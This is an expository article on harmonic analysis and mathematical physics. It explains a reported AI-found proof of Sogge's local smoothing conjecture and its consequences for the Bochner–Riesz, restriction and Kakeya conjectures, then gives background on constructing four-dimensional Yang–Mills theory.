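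For a decade after Bourgain and Demeter's theorem, nobody extended the range of p for which averaging was known to regain almost 1/p. Papers such as *Improved local smoothing estimate for the wave equation in higher dimensions* (2021) made progress on smaller gains. Gan and Wu then lowered the threshold for p to 10/3 in three dimensions and to 2 + 8/(3d − 4) in higher ones. They combined decoupling with a count of how many packets can pass through the same small ball. For this count, they introduced wave packet density, which measures how crowded the packets are at every scale. A later paper by Gan, He, Li and Wu took this approach further. The table gives the smallest p that each result reaches, up to the endpoint.

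| Dimension | Conjecture | Decoupling, 2015 | Gan and Wu, 2025 | Gan, He, Li and Wu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 3.333 | 3.333 |
| 4 | 2.667 | 3.333 | 3 | 2.916 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3 | 2.727 | 2.667 |

These theorems also apply to curved spaces, and in every odd dimension the threshold in the last column equals Minicozzi and Sogge's limit, so any further improvement there had to use flatness. In even dimensions the thresholds were still slightly above the limit. Xiangyu Wang's *Wave Packet Density in Local Smoothing* (2026) narrowed the gap, lowering the four-dimensional threshold to about 2.870. ChatGPT strengthened the paper's central argument, according to the acknowledgments.

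Xiangyu Wang also asked whether the method could do better in flat space alone. The paper constructs an arrangement of packets in flat space for which the wave packet density bound fails below Minicozzi and Sogge's threshold. A refined version of the density, which uses boxes of more varied shapes, weakens this obstruction in three dimensions but doesn't remove it. The arrangement doesn't disprove Sogge's conjecture, because the density bound is a stronger statement, but it means that the most successful method for higher dimensions could not have proved the whole conjecture with either version of the density. *Stein's generalized spherical maximal operator* (2026) notes that the question remained open between 2d/(d−1) and the new thresholds.

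OpenAI's October 2026 proof for all dimensions may not have been its first result in this range. *The square function estimate for the cone in four dimensions* (2026), a preprint from the same month, cites an OpenAI manuscript titled "Critical local smoothing for the three-dimensional wave equation" and dated 24 September. The manuscript is in OpenAI's public repository and was probably part of the 6 October collection. If "critical" has its usual meaning here, the manuscript covers p = 3, which would settle the conjecture in three dimensions more than three weeks before OpenAI's model found the general proof.

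## The proof of local smoothing and what follows from it

OpenAI's theorem settles the whole of Sogge's conjecture for flat space. For every dimension d ≥ 2, every finite p ≥ 2 and every ε > 0, there is a constant C such that every wave u of frequency L with initial shape f satisfies

(∫₁² ‖u(·, t)‖_p^p dt)^(1/p) ≤ C · L^(σ + ε) · ‖f‖_p, where σ = max(0, (d−1)/2 − d/p).

σ is the fixed-time loss minus 1/p above the critical value p = 2d/(d−1), and zero at or below it. The core of the proof is a sharper estimate at the critical value, with (log L)^(2/p) in place of L^ε. In three dimensions this factor is (log L)^(2/3), while the collapsing spherical wave requires only (log L)^(1/3), and nobody knows which power is right. At larger p the theorem keeps the ε, so the 2011 result of Heo, Nazarov and Seeger is still stronger where it applies.

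The fullest explanation by a harmonic analyst is Xiangyu Wang's November 2026 note, *OpenAI's proof of the local smoothing conjecture*. Wang expanded and edited it with help from ChatGPT and Claude.

### A filter made from imaginary distances

Earlier proofs cut the wave into packets. OpenAI's model instead evaluated the wave at complex positions and times. A wave of frequency L is a sum of plane waves such as

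exp(i(x · ξ − t|ξ|)),

each travelling in the direction of its vector ξ, which has length about L. The formula still makes sense for complex x and t. Let e be a unit vector and q a positive number, and replace x with x − iqe and t with t − iq. This multiplies the plane wave by

exp(−q|ξ|(1 − cos θ)) ≈ exp(−qLθ²/2),

where θ is the angle between ξ and e. Plane waves travelling along e keep their full size, and those at angles well beyond 1/√(qL) almost vanish. For L = 1000, the shift q = 1/1000 lets through directions within about a radian of e. The shift q = 1 lets through only those within about two degrees, which is the angular spread of a single wave packet.

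The actual construction allows more general shifts. It adds two real auxiliary variables to each of the d + 1 coordinates of space and time, giving twelve coordinates when d = 3. The model defined a matrix, called the current, at each point of this enlarged space. One of its entries, the density μ, is essentially the squared height of the filtered wave. Each column of the current is a flow without sources or sinks, so whatever enters a region also leaves it. The current is also positive semidefinite, the matrix counterpart of a number that is never negative. The plane waves are added before squaring, so μ still reflects how they reinforce or cancel one another.

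### The auxiliary equation

In the account of OpenAI's post by 杨, the key to the proof is a newly constructed auxiliary partial differential equation. It is a quaternionic Monge–Ampère equation. An ordinary Monge–Ampère equation prescribes the determinant of a function's matrix of second derivatives. In two variables it reads

v_xx · v_yy − (v_xy)² = g(x, y),

where the subscripts stand for derivatives. The quaternionic version treats each space coordinate and its two auxiliary variables as parts of one quaternion, a number with three imaginary units instead of one. Each diagonal entry of the matrix is then a sum of three ordinary second derivatives, and the matrix has d rows instead of 3d.

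The proof fixes the time t and its two auxiliary variables. On a bounded region of the remaining 3d coordinates, called a fibre, it solves

det H(B + v) = λ · μ

with v = 0 on the boundary. Here H is the quaternionic matrix of second derivatives, λ is an enormous constant and B is a fixed function. The unknown v is negative inside the region, and −v is called its depth. The density on the right side ties the equation to the wave: the higher the wave, the deeper the solution.

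The critical exponent comes from counting factors. The determinant is a product of d eigenvalues. The function B supplies one eigenvalue of about λ, so the other d − 1 have to multiply to about μ. If they are roughly equal, each is about μ^(1/(d−1)), and the depth is proportional to this. The proof then multiplies the depth by the density and integrates over the fibre. The result, called the energy, measures

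μ^(1/(d−1)) · μ = μ^(d/(d−1)).

Since μ is a squared height, this is the height to the power 2d/(d−1), and that exponent is the critical value of p. In three dimensions, the depth is proportional to the height and the energy to the height cubed. Without B, all d eigenvalues would contribute, and the power would be 8/3 instead of 3.

### Why the energy stays under control

The energy is a function of three variables, t and its two auxiliary partners. The proof needs the sum of its second derivatives in these variables to be negative or very small. Xiangyu Wang illustrates the reason with a model that has only a time t and one coordinate x between −1 and 1. The current is a matrix with entries a, b, b and c, which satisfy

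a_t + b_x = 0, b_t + c_x = 0 and ac ≥ b².

In this model the auxiliary equation is just v_xx = a, with v = 0 at both ends. Let F be half the integral of depth times density. Integrating by parts gives F = ½∫(v_x)² dx, and differentiating twice in t gives

F″ = −∫(ac − b²) dx − 2m² + (c · v_x at x = 1) − (c · v_x at x = −1),

where m is the average of b. The first two terms can't be positive, so only the flow through the ends can make F curve upwards.

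The factor of a half matters because depth times density alone leaves a determinant of unknown sign in the second derivative, and subtracting half of it cancels this term. The full proof makes a similar correction, which in three dimensions leaves between a half and three quarters of the original energy. The proof handles one narrow cone of directions at a time, and a fixed number of cones covers them all. It arranges the fibres so that, wherever the current reaches the boundary, the filter points away from every direction in which the wave travels. The flow through the boundary is therefore exponentially small once the auxiliary variables are much larger than 1/L.

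If the second derivatives of a function add up to zero or less, its value at any point is at least its average over a ball around that point. So the energy at time 0 limits the energy at later times. This is an unusual way to study a wave because it treats time as another direction in space.

The remaining step is to translate the energy back into norms. Let s be the distance of the two auxiliary time variables from zero. When s is about 1/L, the filter is broad and the energy at time t is comparable to ‖u(·, t)‖_p^p, apart from a factor that is the same at all times. We therefore want to compare the energy at time 0 with the energies at times from 1 to 2, all at s ≈ 1/L. These points lie near the inner edge of the region, where a direct comparison would be very weak. The proof instead moves from s ≈ 1/L to s = 1, then from time 0 to the later time, and then back to s ≈ 1/L.

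Each of the two journeys costs a logarithm. In a plane, a rotationally symmetric function whose second derivatives add up to zero has the form α + β · log s. If it is 0 at s = 1/1000 and 1 at s = 1, it is still only 0.1 at s = 1/500. In general, the comparison retains a fraction of about 1/log L on each journey, so at the critical value of p

∫₁² ‖u(·, t)‖_p^p dt ≤ C · (log L)² · ‖f‖_p^p.

Taking the p-th root gives the factor (log L)^(2/p), and interpolation then covers all other p.

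### Comparison with wave packets and decoupling

Decoupling arguments pass from one angular scale to the next and lose something at each step, so they end with a factor of L^ε. In OpenAI's proof, changing s also changes the angular scale, from a broad cone at s = 1/L to the width of a packet at s = 1. But a single comparison covers all the scales in between and loses only a logarithmic factor.

Xiangyu Wang suggests a second advantage. Each inequality in a chain can lose information about cancellation, whereas the new proof keeps the interference between waves in an exact identity and then drops only a term whose sign is known. This plausibly explains why the method works so well, but it does not prove that the older methods had to fail.

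The new argument also uses the flatness of space, as any proof reaching p = 3 in three dimensions must. In flat space, plane waves are exact solutions, and shifting a solution by a complex constant gives another solution. Neither fact holds in this form in curved space, so the argument doesn't carry over.

Most of the ingredients have precedents in work far from the usual literature on local smoothing. Denis Serre had combined conserved positive matrices with the ordinary Monge–Ampère equation in work on fluids, and Semyon Alesker had solved the quaternionic equation on balls in 2003. The correction to the energy resembles a formula of Toshiki Mabuchi from complex geometry. The new steps are building such a current from a wave and choosing an equation whose energy has the critical exponent.

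### From local smoothing to Bochner–Riesz

Local smoothing implies three other famous conjectures, one after another. The first, the Bochner–Riesz conjecture, is about rebuilding a function from its frequencies. The obvious method keeps every frequency ξ with |ξ| < 1, say, and discards the rest. Charles Fefferman proved in 1971 that in two or more dimensions this sharp cutoff has no bound in any L^p norm except p = 2. A softer cutoff gives each frequency inside the ball the weight (1 − |ξ|²)^α. As *Lecture note on Fourier decoupling theory and its applications* (2026) states the conjecture, this changes the L^p norm by at most a constant factor whenever

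α > max(d · |1/2 − 1/p| − 1/2, 0).

Lennart Carleson and Per Sjölin proved the two-dimensional case long ago.

Because the weight depends only on |ξ|, one can write it as a combination of the oscillations e^(it|ξ|) for different times t, so applying the cutoff to f amounts to averaging waves that start from f. One then splits the ball near its surface into shells of thickness about 1/L, for L = 2, 4, 8 and so on. After rescaling, each shell gives an average over a bounded time of waves of frequency L. By OpenAI's theorem, this average increases the norm by a factor of at most about L^(σ + ε), while the weight in the shell is only about L^(−α). The shells' contributions therefore have a finite sum if α > σ. For p above the critical value, σ equals d(1/2 − 1/p) − 1/2, which is the conjectured threshold. A symmetry between p and p/(p−1) gives the result for p below 2.

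### The restriction conjecture

Elias Stein's restriction conjecture asks when one can meaningfully restrict a function's Fourier transform to a sphere. An equivalent form is easier to picture. Take a function g on the unit sphere with |g| ≤ 1, and add up plane waves of a single frequency in all directions:

Eg(x) = ∫ g(ω) · e^(ix·ω) dω.

The conjecture is that for every p > 2d/(d−1) the L^p norm of Eg over all of space is at most a constant that doesn't depend on g. The example g = 1 shows why p has to be this large. Eg then decays like |x|^(−(d−1)/2), so the integral of |Eg|^p is finite only if p(d−1)/2 > d.

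Terence Tao proved in 1999 that the Bochner–Riesz conjecture implies the restriction conjecture. Direct work on the restriction conjecture had covered only part of the conjectured range of p. *Refinements on the Restriction and Kakeya problems range in ℝ⁴* (Moreira, 2026) cites bounds for p > 22/7 in three dimensions, where the conjectured range is p > 3, and Guth's bound for p > 2.8 in four dimensions, where the conjectured range is p > 8/3. Moreira's paper improved the four-dimensional range in the same month that OpenAI's theorem gave the full range.

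### The Kakeya conjecture and overlapping tubes

A Kakeya set contains a segment of length 1 in every direction. Abram Besicovitch constructed such sets with zero volume about a century ago. The Kakeya conjecture is that every Kakeya set in d-dimensional space nevertheless has dimension d.

Thickening the segments into tubes of width δ turns this into a question about volume. There are about δ^(−(d−1)) clearly different directions, with one tube for each, and each tube has a volume of about δ^(d−1), so the volumes add up to about 1. With δ = 1/1000 in three dimensions, there are about a million tubes with a volume of about a millionth each. If the Kakeya set had dimension d − η, the tubes would overlap so heavily that together they filled a volume of only about δ^η. The task is to rule this out for every η > 0.

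William Beckner, Anthony Carbery, Stephen Semmes and Fernando Soria showed in 1989 how to deduce this from the restriction conjecture. They divided the sphere into caps of width δ, one for each tube. The plane waves from one cap combine into a beam that, after rescaling, has the shape of a tube, and adjusting the phases of g moves the beam to the tube's position. They then gave each beam a random plus or minus sign. Where k tubes overlap, the beams partly cancel, and their total height is typically √k times that of a single beam.

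The restriction conjecture bounds the integral of this height to a power just above 2d/(d−1). Keeping track of the sizes of the beams, one finds that the integral of k^(d/(d−1)) is at most about δ^(−ε), for any ε > 0. In three dimensions the exponent of k is 3/2. Suppose that the tubes fill only a volume V. Their volumes add up to 1, so the average of k on their union is 1/V, and the integral of k^(3/2) is at least

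V · (1/V)^(3/2) = 1/√V.

So V can't be much smaller than δ^(2ε), and because ε was arbitrary, the set has full dimension. This argument uses box-counting dimension, which measures how many small boxes a set meets. With more work, the bound on overlaps also shows that the set has full Hausdorff dimension, which is a stronger result.

### Wang and Zahl's theorem

Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the Kakeya conjecture in three dimensions in 2025. It was still open in higher dimensions in August 2026, when Tao (2026) recounted the problem's history in *Rotating needles in space*. OpenAI's theorem implies the conjecture in every dimension. It also implies the restriction conjecture, which no known argument derives from Kakeya.

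The argument with random signs gives the Kakeya conjecture but not Wang and Zahl's main theorem. It needs tubes in different directions, while their theorem allows many tubes to point the same way, as long as not too many lie inside any one convex region. The Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 wrote in *王的猜想，被AI一夜通关* (2026) that the human breakthrough had become a special case of an AI result within a year and a half, which is true only of the conjecture itself.

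The two proofs also have very little in common. In their 2025 proof, Wang and Zahl analysed how tubes can cluster at different scales. OpenAI's proof of local smoothing doesn't use tubes, which appear only when one deduces Kakeya from it. Anyone who wants to understand the geometry of overlapping tubes will probably still learn more from the 2025 proof.

### Checks and later work

OpenAI's Lean proof covers local smoothing itself. 杨 describes Kakeya and restriction as consequences of that theorem and mentions no formal proof of either. Unless someone has also formalised the deductions, these results rest on a machine-checked theorem and on deductions that people proved on paper. This gives little reason to doubt them, since analysts have known the last two deductions for decades and the first is short.

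The formal statement needs a constant C that doesn't depend on f or L. If C could change with f, the inequality would be trivial, because one could choose C large enough for each wave.

On expert advice, OpenAI published this proof without an organised group to study it, so harmonic analysts' responses have to be gathered from individual papers. In a note on the proof, Xiangyu Wang treats the result as a theorem and works through the argument in detail, including the existence of solutions to the auxiliary equation. The main difficulty for readers seems to be the unfamiliar tools. Wang writes for analysts who may never have seen a quaternionic Monge–Ampère equation, and marks several algebraic parts that they can skip at first.

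*The Dirichlet problem for quaternionic Monge–Ampère equations on flat quaternionic quotients* (2026) is more guarded, saying only that OpenAI "claims" a proof, but it supports a crucial part of that proof. The energy argument requires the auxiliary equation to have a smooth solution on every fibre. OpenAI's manuscript proves this result in an appendix, and the later paper proves a more general existence theorem that includes it as a special case.

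Other mathematicians have begun to build on the result. Guth, Hong Wang and Zhang had deduced local smoothing in the plane from a square function estimate. *The square function estimates for cones in arbitrary dimensions and elliptic quadrics* (2026) goes in the opposite direction and uses OpenAI's critical estimate and parts of its quaternionic construction to study square functions in every dimension. None of these papers replaces the proof with a simpler one, whereas O'Donnell, Kintali, and Mazor and Pass did so for ETH.

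## What it means for a quantum field theory to exist

Everyone agreed on what ETH and the local smoothing conjecture meant long before OpenAI's models settled them, but OpenAI's physics result is about whether certain theories exist, and "exist" needs a definition. Physicists have used Yang–Mills theory for half a century and their predictions have matched experiments, but nobody had shown that any exact mathematical object has the properties they ascribe to the theory.

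### Fields that act on themselves

Electromagnetism is the simplest gauge theory. In quantum mechanics, the wave function of a charged particle has a phase at each point of space and time, an angle one can picture as the hand of a clock. Only differences between phases have physical effects, so turning every clock by the same angle changes nothing. Gauge symmetry is stronger, because it allows the clock at each point to be turned by a different angle. Comparing clocks at two points then requires a rule for carrying a reading from one to the other, and the electromagnetic potential A is this rule. It changes along with the clocks in a way that leaves the electric and magnetic fields the same.

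In 1954 Chen Ning Yang and Robert Mills replaced the angle with an element of a larger group, whose elements behave like rotations in space. The order of two such rotations matters. Turning a book first about a vertical axis and then about a horizontal one leaves it in a different position from doing the reverse. The components of A therefore become matrices, and the field strength F gains a third term:

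F_μν = ∂_μA_ν − ∂_νA_μ + (A_μA_ν − A_νA_μ).

For ordinary angles the bracket is zero. When it isn't zero, the energy of the field, which depends on the square of F, contains products of three and four A's as well as products of two. The products of two describe waves that pass through one another, and the additional products make the waves deflect one another. Two beams of light cross with almost no effect because photons carry no electric charge, but gluons carry the "colour" charge that they act on, as Antipov (2026) explains in *Теория Янга — Миллса простыми словами*.

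The classical Yang–Mills equations describe massless waves that travel at the speed of light. This was a problem because massless carriers normally produce long-range forces, and the nuclear forces have a very short range. According to a DoNews column, Yang recalled in 2019 that the theory predicted a charged particle without mass, which nobody had ever seen. Yang and Mills published anyway, partly because they found the theory beautiful. Wolfgang Pauli had reached similar results earlier but did not publish them because of the massless particle problem.

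Physicists solved the problem for the weak force by adding another field, the Higgs field. For the strong force they added nothing of the kind. They found instead that the quantum theory behaves very differently from the classical equations at long distances. With the group SU(3), and with quarks included, it is QCD. Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, in *Quantum Yang–Mills Theory*, list three properties QCD must have that its classical version lacks:

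- a mass gap, so that every excitation of the vacuum costs at least a fixed amount of energy;
- confinement, which keeps quarks inside particles such as protons;
- chiral symmetry breaking, which means that the vacuum has less symmetry than the equations do when the quarks' masses are zero.

Experiments and computer simulations support all three, but when Jaffe and Witten wrote, no convincing theoretical calculation had shown any of them in full QCD.

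Confinement means that pulling a quark away from an antiquark never produces a free quark. The gluon field between them forms something like a stretched string, and its energy grows with its length. Eventually there is enough energy to create another quark and antiquark, which leaves two bound pairs. The energy of the gluon field and of the quarks' motion also accounts for most of a proton's mass.

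### Calculating without a definition

In his slides *Yang–Mills for mathematicians* (2019), Sourav Chatterjee calls "What is a QFT?" an open question in physics as well as mathematics, and remarks on how accurately physicists can predict without an answer. They usually start from a formula for averages over all possible fields. For a scalar field φ, which has a single number at each point, it reads

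⟨Q⟩ = (1/Z) ∫ Q(φ) · e^(−S(φ)) · ∏ dφ(x).

Q is the quantity of interest. The action S is large for fields that vary rapidly, so those fields get little weight. Z makes the weights add up to 1. The product over all points x is meant to be a volume on the space of fields.

No such volume exists. A cube of side 1 in n dimensions holds 2^n cubes of side 1/2, and in infinitely many dimensions it holds infinitely many. If the small cubes all have the same positive volume, the large one must have infinite volume. The factor e^(−S) is also ill-defined on its own. Aizenman and Duminil-Copin point out in *Marginal triviality of the scaling limits* (2019) that S is almost surely infinite even for the free field, which has no interactions.

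For the free field, mathematicians can avoid the formula. They specify the correlations between the values of φ at different points, and Minlos's theorem then guarantees that a probability measure with those correlations exists. But a typical field drawn from this measure is too rough to have a value at any point. In four dimensions, its average over a ball of radius r has a typical size of about 1/r, so halving the radius doubles the typical size. Averages over regions are still well defined, but an interaction such as φ⁴ requires taking the fourth power of the field at each point, which is undefined.

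Physicists deal with this through renormalisation, in which they ignore detail below some small distance and let the constants in S depend on that distance. As the distance shrinks, the constants may tend to infinity, but in a successful calculation the predictions converge. Gauge fields add a further complication because infinitely many versions of A describe the same physical situation.

The predictions themselves usually come from a perturbation series, a sum of powers of the interaction strength. Such series generally diverge. A single variable is enough to show the problem. Let x be a random number from the standard bell curve, and consider the average of e^(−λx⁴). Expanding in powers of λ gives

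1 − 3λ + 52.5λ² − 1732.5λ³ + …

For λ = 0.01, these four terms add up to 0.9735, and the true average is about 0.9740. The terms keep shrinking up to λ⁷ and then grow, until the one in λ²⁰ is larger than 3. The same eventually happens for every positive λ, however small, because the average is infinite for every negative λ, and a power series that converged on one side of zero would also converge on the other. The first few terms give an excellent approximation when λ is small, but the full series has no sum, so it can't define the theory. When the interaction is strong, even the first terms are useless.

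Simulations on a grid also cover much of the strongly interacting case, so few physicists felt an urgent need for a definition. The blog post *Yang-Mills Exists* (4gravitons, 2026) adds that most physicists didn't know enough mathematics to look for one, and most mathematicians didn't know enough physics.

### The axioms

To prove that a quantum field theory exists, one constructs an object and shows that it satisfies a list of axioms. Arthur Wightman's, from the 1950s, are the closest to ordinary quantum mechanics. A theory consists of a space of states and a set of field operators that act on them. In plain words, the main axioms are these:

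- Shifts in space and time, rotations and changes of velocity act consistently on the states and fields, as special relativity requires.
- No state has negative energy.
- Exactly one state, the vacuum, looks the same to all observers.
- Fields in two regions that no light signal can connect are independent, so the order in which one measures them makes no difference.
- The fields make sense once one averages them over a region, and acting with them on the vacuum gets arbitrarily close to every state.

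Such operators are hard to construct directly, so most work starts from a Euclidean theory, in which time is imaginary. A state of energy E oscillates like e^(−iEt), and replacing t with −iτ turns this into the decay e^(−Eτ). Time then behaves like a fourth direction of space, and a quantum field often becomes a random field that one can study with probability theory. *Yang-Mills for probabilists* (Chatterjee, 2018) describes a Euclidean construction as the first step towards the quantum theory.

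Konrad Osterwalder and Robert Schrader found conditions under which one can return to real time and recover Wightman's axioms. Their 1973 theorem needed an additional growth condition, which they supplied in 1975. The table gives James Glimm and Jaffe's stricter version, as Douglas, Hoback and colleagues (2026) state it in *Formalization of QFT*.

| Axiom | What the random field must satisfy | Its main purpose |
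|---|---|---|
| Analyticity | Averages of products of any number of fields are finite | Makes the correlations well defined |
| Regularity | A fixed bound limits how strongly the field fluctuates | Allows the return to real time |
| Euclidean invariance | Shifts, rotations and reflections don't change the probabilities | Gives special relativity |
| Reflection positivity | Every quantity measured at positive times has a non-negative average product with its mirror image | Gives a space of states and non-negative energies |
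| Ergodicity | Averaging one sample over a long time gives the same result as averaging over all samples | Gives a single vacuum |

Reflection positivity, the least obvious of these conditions, applies to any quantity that depends only on positive times. It requires that the product of the quantity and its mirror image never has a negative average. Taking the mirror image means swapping positive and negative times and taking the complex conjugate. In the quantum theory, this average becomes the squared length of a state, which can't be negative. Suppose a random signal has correlation e^(−|s|) between two times a distance s apart. Its values at times τ and −τ have average product e^(−2τ), which is positive. A signal with correlation cos(s) is also a valid random process, but at τ = π/2 the average product is cos(π) = −1, so no quantum theory corresponds to it.

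These axioms don't fit gauge theories perfectly. Peter Woit, a mathematical physicist at Columbia University, complained in *Formalization of QFT?* that there is no accepted definition of a quantum field theory, and that Glimm and Jaffe's version doesn't apply to the theories of fundamental physics. In a comment below the post, Erhard Seiler, who wrote a 1982 monograph on the subject, pointed out that requiring a probability measure excludes some theories physicists care about, such as those with a topological term in the action. The Wightman and Osterwalder–Schrader axioms may suit gauge-invariant quantities such as energy density, but Seiler doubted that these quantities capture everything in QCD. One could add observables spread along closed loops, but nobody has proved a matching reconstruction theorem for them.

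This is a fair criticism of the definition, but an existence theorem still has content. Satisfying the axioms is a minimum requirement, and which observables a construction includes is a separate question.

### Theories constructed before 2026

The free field satisfies the axioms in any number of dimensions, and Douglas, Hoback and colleagues had formalised the four-dimensional case in Lean by March 2026. Interacting examples were much harder to construct. In the 1970s Glimm, Jaffe and others constructed scalar theories with polynomial interactions in two dimensions, one of space and one of time. These theories contain particles of definite mass that scatter off one another. The perturbation series agrees with the exact scattering term by term, although such series generally diverge. The φ⁴ theory in three dimensions followed.

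Progress was slower for gauge theories. David Brydges, Jürg Fröhlich and Seiler constructed a two-dimensional theory of an electromagnetic field and a charged scalar field. When Jaffe and Witten described the Clay problem, this was the only interacting gauge theory known to satisfy all the axioms. Pure Yang–Mills theory in two dimensions is comparatively easy because gauge symmetry removes most of the difficulty. But in March 2026 the three-dimensional version was still open, and so was the two-dimensional version with a Higgs field. In May, *A tree-free approach to 3D Yang-Mills Langevin dynamic* (2026) described the three-dimensional measure as "yet to be defined". *Construction of the 2D non-Abelian Yang-Mills-Higgs measure via stochastic quantisation* (2026) appeared only in November, after OpenAI had announced its result for four dimensions.

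Nobody had an example of an interacting theory in four dimensions, and the obvious candidate, φ⁴ theory, had failed. In the early 1980s, Aizenman and Fröhlich independently showed that φ⁴ theory becomes free in five or more dimensions, as *The work of Hugo Duminil-Copin* (2022) recounts. One defines the theory on a grid and looks at fields L grid steps apart. As the grid gets finer, L grows so that the physical distance stays fixed. In a free theory, the average product of four fields follows from the averages for pairs. The relative deviation from this rule measures the interaction, and in d dimensions it is at most about L^(4−d). For d = 5 this bound is 1/L, which goes to zero as L grows, but for d = 4 it is constant, so it doesn't settle whether the theory is free.

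Aizenman and Duminil-Copin settled the four-dimensional case by showing that the interaction still fades, but only like a power of 1/log L. Their theorem covers every φ⁴ field that arises as a limit of such grids and whose correlations vanish at large distances, however strong the interaction is on the grid. It doesn't cover a φ⁴ theory constructed in another way. The mathematician Arnold Neumaier correctly pointed this out in the comments on Woit's post, but nobody has constructed one.

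Physicists expected Yang–Mills theory to avoid this problem because of asymptotic freedom, the weakening of its interaction at short distances, which φ⁴ theory lacks. In the same discussion, Woit wrote that pushing Bałaban's forty-year-old programme harder was not a plausible way forward. OpenAI's model found its proof within months of that comment, using a method that follows Bałaban's.

### The two halves of the Clay problem

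The Clay Mathematics Institute made Yang–Mills theory one of its seven Millennium Prize Problems in 2000, each with a $1 million prize. The official statement, written by Jaffe and Witten, requires a proof that, for every compact simple gauge group, a non-trivial quantum Yang–Mills theory exists on four-dimensional space and has a mass gap Δ > 0. These groups include SU(2) and SU(3), but not U(1), the gauge group of electromagnetism.

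The existence half requires more than satisfying the axioms. A free field with mass m satisfies them and even has a mass gap, but it isn't Yang–Mills theory. Jaffe and Witten therefore ask for quantum fields that correspond to the gauge-invariant expressions built from F, such as the trace of F_μν · F_ρσ. At short distances, the correlations of these fields must agree with the predictions of perturbation theory. This is why the committee that examined OpenAI's proof had to devise its own tests.

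A footnote to the problem also excludes proofs that show only that a sequence of approximate theories converges. One can often find such a sequence in a bounded collection of theories without learning anything about its limit, so a proof must also show that the limit has the required properties.

The second half is about the energies the theory allows. The vacuum has energy zero, and the theory has a mass gap if, for some Δ > 0, no state has an energy between 0 and Δ. The largest such Δ is the mass of the lightest particle. It must be finite, which rules out a theory with only a vacuum.

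A quantum field theory can exist without having a mass gap. Electromagnetism without charges satisfies the Wightman axioms, but it has no gap because a photon can have arbitrarily little energy. A proof that Yang–Mills theory exists therefore does not rule out massless gluons that travel across the universe as light does. The evidence against such gluons comes from experiments and simulations, but the prize requires a proof of the gap, and Antipov reports that nobody had one as of 1 December.

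The gap matters because it limits the range of the force. Jaffe and Witten note that with a gap Δ, correlations between fields at distant points x and y are at most e^(−C|x−y|) for any C below Δ, in units where the speed of light and Planck's constant (divided by 2π) are 1. In ordinary units, a gap of energy Δ corresponds to a length of ħc/Δ. In QCD, the gap is set by the lightest particle, the pion. Its rest energy is about 140 million electronvolts, so the length is 1.4 × 10^(−15) metres, roughly the distance over which protons and neutrons attract one another. At ten times this distance, the exponential factor is about 1/22,000. In pure Yang–Mills theory, the lightest particle should be a glueball, a bound state of gluons alone, which is nearly twice as heavy as a proton in simulations.

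Jaffe and Witten also expected the gap to help prove that the theory exists. It is easier to construct a theory in a finite box than in infinite space, and a gap that stayed above some fixed value for boxes of every size would help control the limit as the box grows. OpenAI's existence proof doesn't establish a gap, so it couldn't rely on one for this.

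## How the Yang–Mills and QCD theories are constructed

A theory of gluons on a grid of points is easy to define exactly. It is harder to show that the predictions approach a definite limit as the grid becomes finer, and that this limit is a relativistic quantum theory. Tadeusz Bałaban developed much of the method for doing this in the 1980s. OpenAI's proof builds partly on his work, so understanding his method helps in understanding the new proof.

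### Fields on a grid

The construction replaces a four-dimensional box with a grid of spacing a. The potential A is a rule for comparing clocks at different points. On a grid, one needs a rule only for each pair of neighbouring points, so the link between them carries one element U of the gauge group. U is an angle in electromagnetism and a 3 × 3 matrix with eight free parameters for SU(3).

Multiplying the four elements around a small square gives U_P, which equals 1 if there is no field there. Take angles as an example, and suppose that those around a square are 0.3, 0.1, −0.2 and 0.1, which add up to 0.3. Turning the clock at one corner by 0.5 adds 0.5 to one link and subtracts it from the next, so the total stays the same. With matrices, U_P itself can change, but its trace doesn't. Kenneth Wilson used this in 1974 to write down an action with exact gauge symmetry:

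S = (2N/g²) · Σ (1 − (1/N) · Re tr U_P).

The sum runs over all the squares, N is 3 for SU(3), and g is the strength of the interaction. Each term is zero when U_P = 1 and positive otherwise. For smooth fields on a fine grid, the sum approaches the classical Yang–Mills action, the integral of the squared field strength.

The average of a quantity Q is then

⟨Q⟩ = (1/Z) ∫ Q(U) · e^(−S(U)) · ∏ dU.

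This formula is well defined, unlike the similar one for continuous fields, because its product has finitely many factors and the group has a finite volume, which one can set to 1. A grid with ten points per side has 10,000 points and 40,000 links, so for SU(3) the average is an ordinary integral over 320,000 variables. The many equivalent versions of A are not a problem, because summing over all of them gives a finite result. Physicists have used such integrals for decades to compute the masses of protons and other particles.

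Halving the spacing multiplies the number of variables by 16. Nothing so far guarantees that the averages converge as the spacing shrinks to zero, or that the limit still contains an interaction.

### Averaging out short distances

Bałaban's method carries out renormalisation in stages, starting with the finest details. Each stage divides the grid into blocks, assigns an average link to each pair of neighbouring blocks, and integrates over all the fine fields that have these averages. The result is a theory on a coarser grid, with a new action but the same long-distance predictions. Repeating this eventually gives a grid of some fixed spacing, however fine the original was.

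The idea is easiest to see in two dimensions, where each link belongs to only two squares. Let θ be the angle on a shared link, and let A and B be the sums of the other three angles in the left and right squares. The shared link has opposite signs in the two squares. If each square has a bell-curve weight of variance t, the combined weight is

exp(−(A + θ)²/2t − (B − θ)²/2t).

The most likely value of θ is (B − A)/2. Writing θ as this value plus a deviation y turns the exponent into −(A + B)²/4t − y²/t. Integrating over y contributes only a constant, which leaves a bell curve in A + B, the total angle around the merged rectangle. The new weight has the same form as the old one, but with variance 2t instead of t. This is largely why Yang–Mills theory is much easier in two dimensions.

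In four dimensions each link belongs to six squares, so integrating over it couples all six. The new action then contains larger loops and products of loops, and later steps add more. Most of these terms fade, and those that depend on finer variations of the field typically shrink by a factor of about four each time the spacing doubles. The coefficient 1/g² doesn't fade, and a proof has to track it closely through all the steps.

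Bałaban used the same strategy as the example. For given block averages, he first found the fine field with the lowest action, then integrated over deviations from it. When g is small, the deviations approximately follow a bell curve, and integrals over bell curves have exact formulas.

### Asymptotic freedom

The value of g depends on the distance at which one looks. Let μ be an energy, which corresponds to a distance of 1/μ, and let Λ be the fixed energy near which the interaction becomes strong. At the lowest order of approximation,

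1/g² = (11N/24π²) · ln(μ/Λ).

For N = 3 the factor in front of the logarithm is about 0.139.

| μ/Λ | 1/g² | g² |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.32 | 3.12 |
| 1,000 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| 1 million | 1.92 | 0.52 |
| 10^12 | 3.85 | 0.26 |

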